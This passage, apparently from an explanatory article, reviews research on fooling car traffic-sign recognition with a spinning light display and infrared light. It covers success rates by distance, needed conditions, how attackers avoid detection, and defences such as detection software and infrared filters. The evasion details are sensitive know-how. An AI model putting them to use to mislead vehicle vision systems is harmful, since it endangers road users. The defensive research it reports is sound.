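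Making the display smaller made it less effective close up. A 10 cm version in front of a speed limit sign fooled the networks in less than 5% of frames at 5 metres, but in 39% to 100% at longer distances. If a car stores sign readings, this could help the attacker, because the car might store the wrong sign from 20 metres away, or hurt the attacker, because the car might correct its reading at 5 metres.

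The display works only in dim light, because the camera's exposure has to last for at least one full rotation. The hardware is still visible up close in daylight, when the attack doesn't work and road crews are most likely to be around. Kühr and colleagues say the spinning display looks transparent when its lights are off. It may look that way to a passing driver, but a worker at arm's length would probably notice the motor. Their portable version reduces the risk of discovery because the attacker can take it down quickly.

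Neither attack works on every car, because both need a camera without an infrared filter. Zimmer and colleagues say that many modern vehicles lack this filter because it adds cost and reduces performance in low light. Kühr and colleagues tested networks with a separate camera module, not a complete commercial vehicle.

Infrared light can also show up in the car's own recordings as red, purple or magenta, so an investigator could find it after a crash even if no witness saw anything unusual. Zimmer and colleagues built software that detects these attacks with an F1 score of up to 99%. The F1 score combines the share of attacks the software catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Kühr and colleagues also recommend infrared filters, which would block the light no matter how well the attacker hid its source.
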